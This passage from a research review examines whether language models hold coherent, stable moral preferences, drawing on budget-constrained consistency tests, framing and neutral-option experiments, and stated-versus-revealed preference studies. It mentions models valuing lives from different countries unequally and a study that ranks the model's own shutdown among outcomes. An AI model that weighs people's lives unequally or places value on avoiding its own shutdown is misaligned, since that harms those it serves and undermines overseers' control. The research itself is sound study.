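- use personal data without consent for the benefit of society
- risk harming a few people to save many
- restrict people's autonomy to improve overall welfare.

A single set of answers cannot contradict itself in the way that GARP tests for. Seror therefore gave the answers prices. In one round, they had to satisfy

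2q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄ + q₅ = 12,

so each extra point of agreement with the first statement cost two points elsewhere. A model could answer 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 or 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, but not 3 throughout, which would cost 18.

Unlike more money, more agreement isn't always better, since someone's ideal answer may be exactly 3. So in other rounds, Seror counted points from the opposite end of some or all of the scales, which made disagreement use up the budget instead. There were 32 possible sets of ends and five places for the doubled price, giving 160 rounds. Before these rounds, each model answered once without a budget. Seror treated that answer as the model's ideal and kept it out of reach in every later round, so the model always had to trade one answer against another.

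Because models make arithmetic mistakes, Seror listed 100 sets of answers in each prompt for them to choose from, drawn at random from the 521 that fit the budget. Even a perfectly coherent chooser may violate GARP when most of the possible answers are missing, so Seror compared each model's CCEI with those of 1,000 simulated choosers who picked at random from the same lists.

Two models scored higher than 99% of their random counterparts, five more scored higher than 95%, and another two higher than 90%. The other 30 didn't reach the 90% threshold. If all 39 had answered at random, about two would have passed the 95% threshold by chance. Seven did, so some models probably had consistent preferences, but one or two of the passes may well be accidental.

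The seven models were versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4, Llama 3 70B, Qwen1.5 110B, Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3.2 1B. Llama 3.2 1B is very small, so it would be among the least coherent if it follows the trend in *Utility Engineering*.

These results look much weaker than the 92% accuracy on pairs, but the task is much harder because a model has to compare 100 rows of five numbers, many of them nearly alike. Some models always picked the first option, and a Mistral model added a note calling its answer "just a random selection". A model may fail here because it can't handle the list rather than because it has no moral preferences.

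Seror also estimated each model's ideal answers, which ranged from 2.2 to 3.06 for the seven models, close to the neutral point of 2.5. This is weak evidence of moderate views, because random choices would also average 2.5 across all the rounds.

To compare the seven models, Seror built 500 mixed datasets with about 20 decisions from each model and sorted the models into groups whose combined choices satisfied GARP. Gemini, Qwen and Mixtral were grouped together most often, in 48% of the datasets, and GPT-4 and Llama 3.2 1B least often, in 24%. These percentages depend on how many decisions each dataset contains, because fewer decisions leave less room for contradictions. They are therefore more useful for ranking pairs of models than for measuring how much of their morality two models share.

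### A neutral answer changes the result

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether small changes in how a question is asked alter the values expressed by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. On 180 opinion questions, they reversed the order of the answers or asked for an answer's number instead of its text. These changes often moved the average answer by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the standard deviation between the human answers of 15 countries.

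They also had models judge 600 pairs of job application letters, which GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They varied whether the model rated the letters together or separately, whether it gave reasons first, whether the scale had four, five or six points, and whether the model played a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach. Changing the scale significantly affected the ratings on five of the six cultural dimensions, though by small amounts, and each of the other changes significantly affected three. Ratings on acceptance of hierarchy changed significantly only with the scale.

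Khan and colleagues then turned to the exchange rates. GPT-4o compared lives from 11 countries on a four-point scale without a neutral answer, and it favoured some countries over others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that answer every time. Khan and colleagues conclude that the model largely constructs its answers in response to how it is asked. They scored countries by average ratings and didn't refit the exchange rates, so they reproduced the general pattern but not the ten-to-one rate.

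The neutral answer is open to interpretation too. It is the safe reply to a question about whose life is worth more, and OpenAI may well have trained GPT-4o to give it. People who say they have no preference between two groups may still favour one when they have to choose.

Forcing a model to choose also can't create a ranking if the model is indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues noticed that when two outcomes were close in value, GPT-4o tended to answer A, the first option, in both orders. It did so when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. They interpret the repeated A as expressing indifference, although a fixed bias toward the first option would produce the same answers. Either way, averaging the two orders gives 50%. If GPT-4o had no preference between two countries, its exchange rate between them would be close to one.

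Something must therefore have tipped the choice toward certain countries, perhaps a tiebreaker rather than a belief that some lives are worth more. One possible tiebreaker is a guess about where people most need help, which would fit the ranking of Pakistan above China and China above the United States.

Offering GPT-4o a choice between saving five American lives and one Japanese life, with a neutral answer available, would help to settle whether it values lives equally. It should save the five if it does, and the one if it follows the fitted exchange rate. A neutral answer would fit neither and would suggest that the model was avoiding the comparison.

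The NeurIPS version of *Utility Engineering* does not cite Khan and colleagues, who object to the lack of a neutral option. It shows that GPT-4o's choices aren't noise by comparing them with random answers, but this comparison doesn't address the objection.

### Three accounts of the same choices

The dispute matters most when an answer has consequences, for example if an AI agent that previously ranked countries in a questionnaire now controls a real charitable budget.

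Mazeika and colleagues would expect a model's spending to follow the ranking fitted to its choices. They use "utility" in a technical sense that requires no feelings or understanding. On their view, if a ranking fitted to some of a model's choices predicts others, it represents the model's values in the sense that matters for forecasting its behavior.

The researchers have two kinds of evidence beyond the paired choices. Utilities computed from Llama 3.3 70B's internal activations with a linear formula predicted its choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did, while those computed for Llama 3.2 1B did little better than chance. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. The first result has the same weakness as the evidence from features linked to giving,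 because a model that only predicts people's rankings also has to represent them internally.

Another account is that the ranking belongs to whatever role the prompt evokes. The charity agent would then spend according to the questionnaire only if both situations evoked the same role. *Utility Engineering* itself contains good evidence for this account. Prompts such as "You are Joe Biden" produced a separate set of utilities for each politician. The correlation was 0.98 between the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but 0.13 between Sanders and Donald Trump. As with Horton's selfish and fair personas, at most one of these rankings could be the model's own.

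*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) applies this idea to the settings in which companies deploy models. It fits separate utilities for each deployment context, using 50 outcomes that include averted deaths in seven regions and the model's own shutdown. It found that the context changes how models rank countries, and it questions whether utilities and exchange rates are stable properties of a model.

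Other evidence suggests that fitted utilities are stable across contexts. When Mazeika and colleagues placed the questions after long software-engineering logs, the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed. They also stayed similar across seven languages and several wordings. But the logs didn't give the models a new role to play, so the log result is stronger evidence against sensitivity to irrelevant text than against sensitivity to roles.

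The role account also has to explain why models often don't take on a role when told to. When Khan and colleagues told models to answer as people from particular countries, the gap between the models' answers and human answers was on average 6.1 times the gap between different countries' answers. An automatically optimized prompt reduced this ratio to 1.9. A default assistant character might still be stable enough to predict behavior. If so, the first two accounts would imply the same behavior in most ordinary uses.

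Khan and colleagues hold that such rankings are partly artefacts of forced choice. If they are right, the charity agent might divide its money equally or ask its client for instructions, and favour one country only if the task made it pick one. In most real tasks an agent can compromise or ask, but in some, such as deciding which patient to treat first, it can't. This explanation is most convincing for close comparisons, which include many of the ethically sensitive ones. It is less convincing when the options differ greatly in value, because models then choose the same one whichever is listed first.

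### From stated preferences to actions

*Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies economists' distinction between stated and revealed preferences to language models by comparing the principles a model states in general terms with its decisions in concrete scenarios. Mazeika and colleagues say their own method mainly measures stated preferences, because the model only reports which outcome it would prefer.

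*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose between pairs of values, then to choose actions in written dilemmas that set the same values against each other. The rank correlation between the two orderings of values was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude, so the stated values did not predict which actions the models chose.

Choices of action were more consistent than stated values. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, Claude scored 0.76 for actions across five contexts and 0.55 for stated values across five wordings. GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.63. This supports the idea that models have stable tendencies, but it is evidence against using direct questions to learn about them. The dilemmas were still hypothetical, and no action had any effect outside the text.

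Training can also change a model's ranking of options without making the ranking better at predicting the model's answers to open questions. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to vote like a simulated assembly of American citizens, which raised its agreement with the assembly on new questions from 73.2% to 90.6%. When asked open questions, the model named its own highest-ranked option 36.6% of the time before training and 30.0% afterwards. They take this as a sign that training mostly preserved the link between the model's utilities and its open answers, although the link was already weak in this small model.

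Zhou and Ackerman came closer to testing transfer with a writing experiment, in which models wrote no better for rewards they had ranked high. This result counts against the strongest form of Mazeika and colleagues' claim, but it has other possible explanations. A model trained to do its best on every request may already be writing as well as it can, and it has little evidence that a better essay will save lives. The role account and the forced-choice account both fit the result, since a model may rank outcomes when asked to judge them without those rankings affecting how well it writes.
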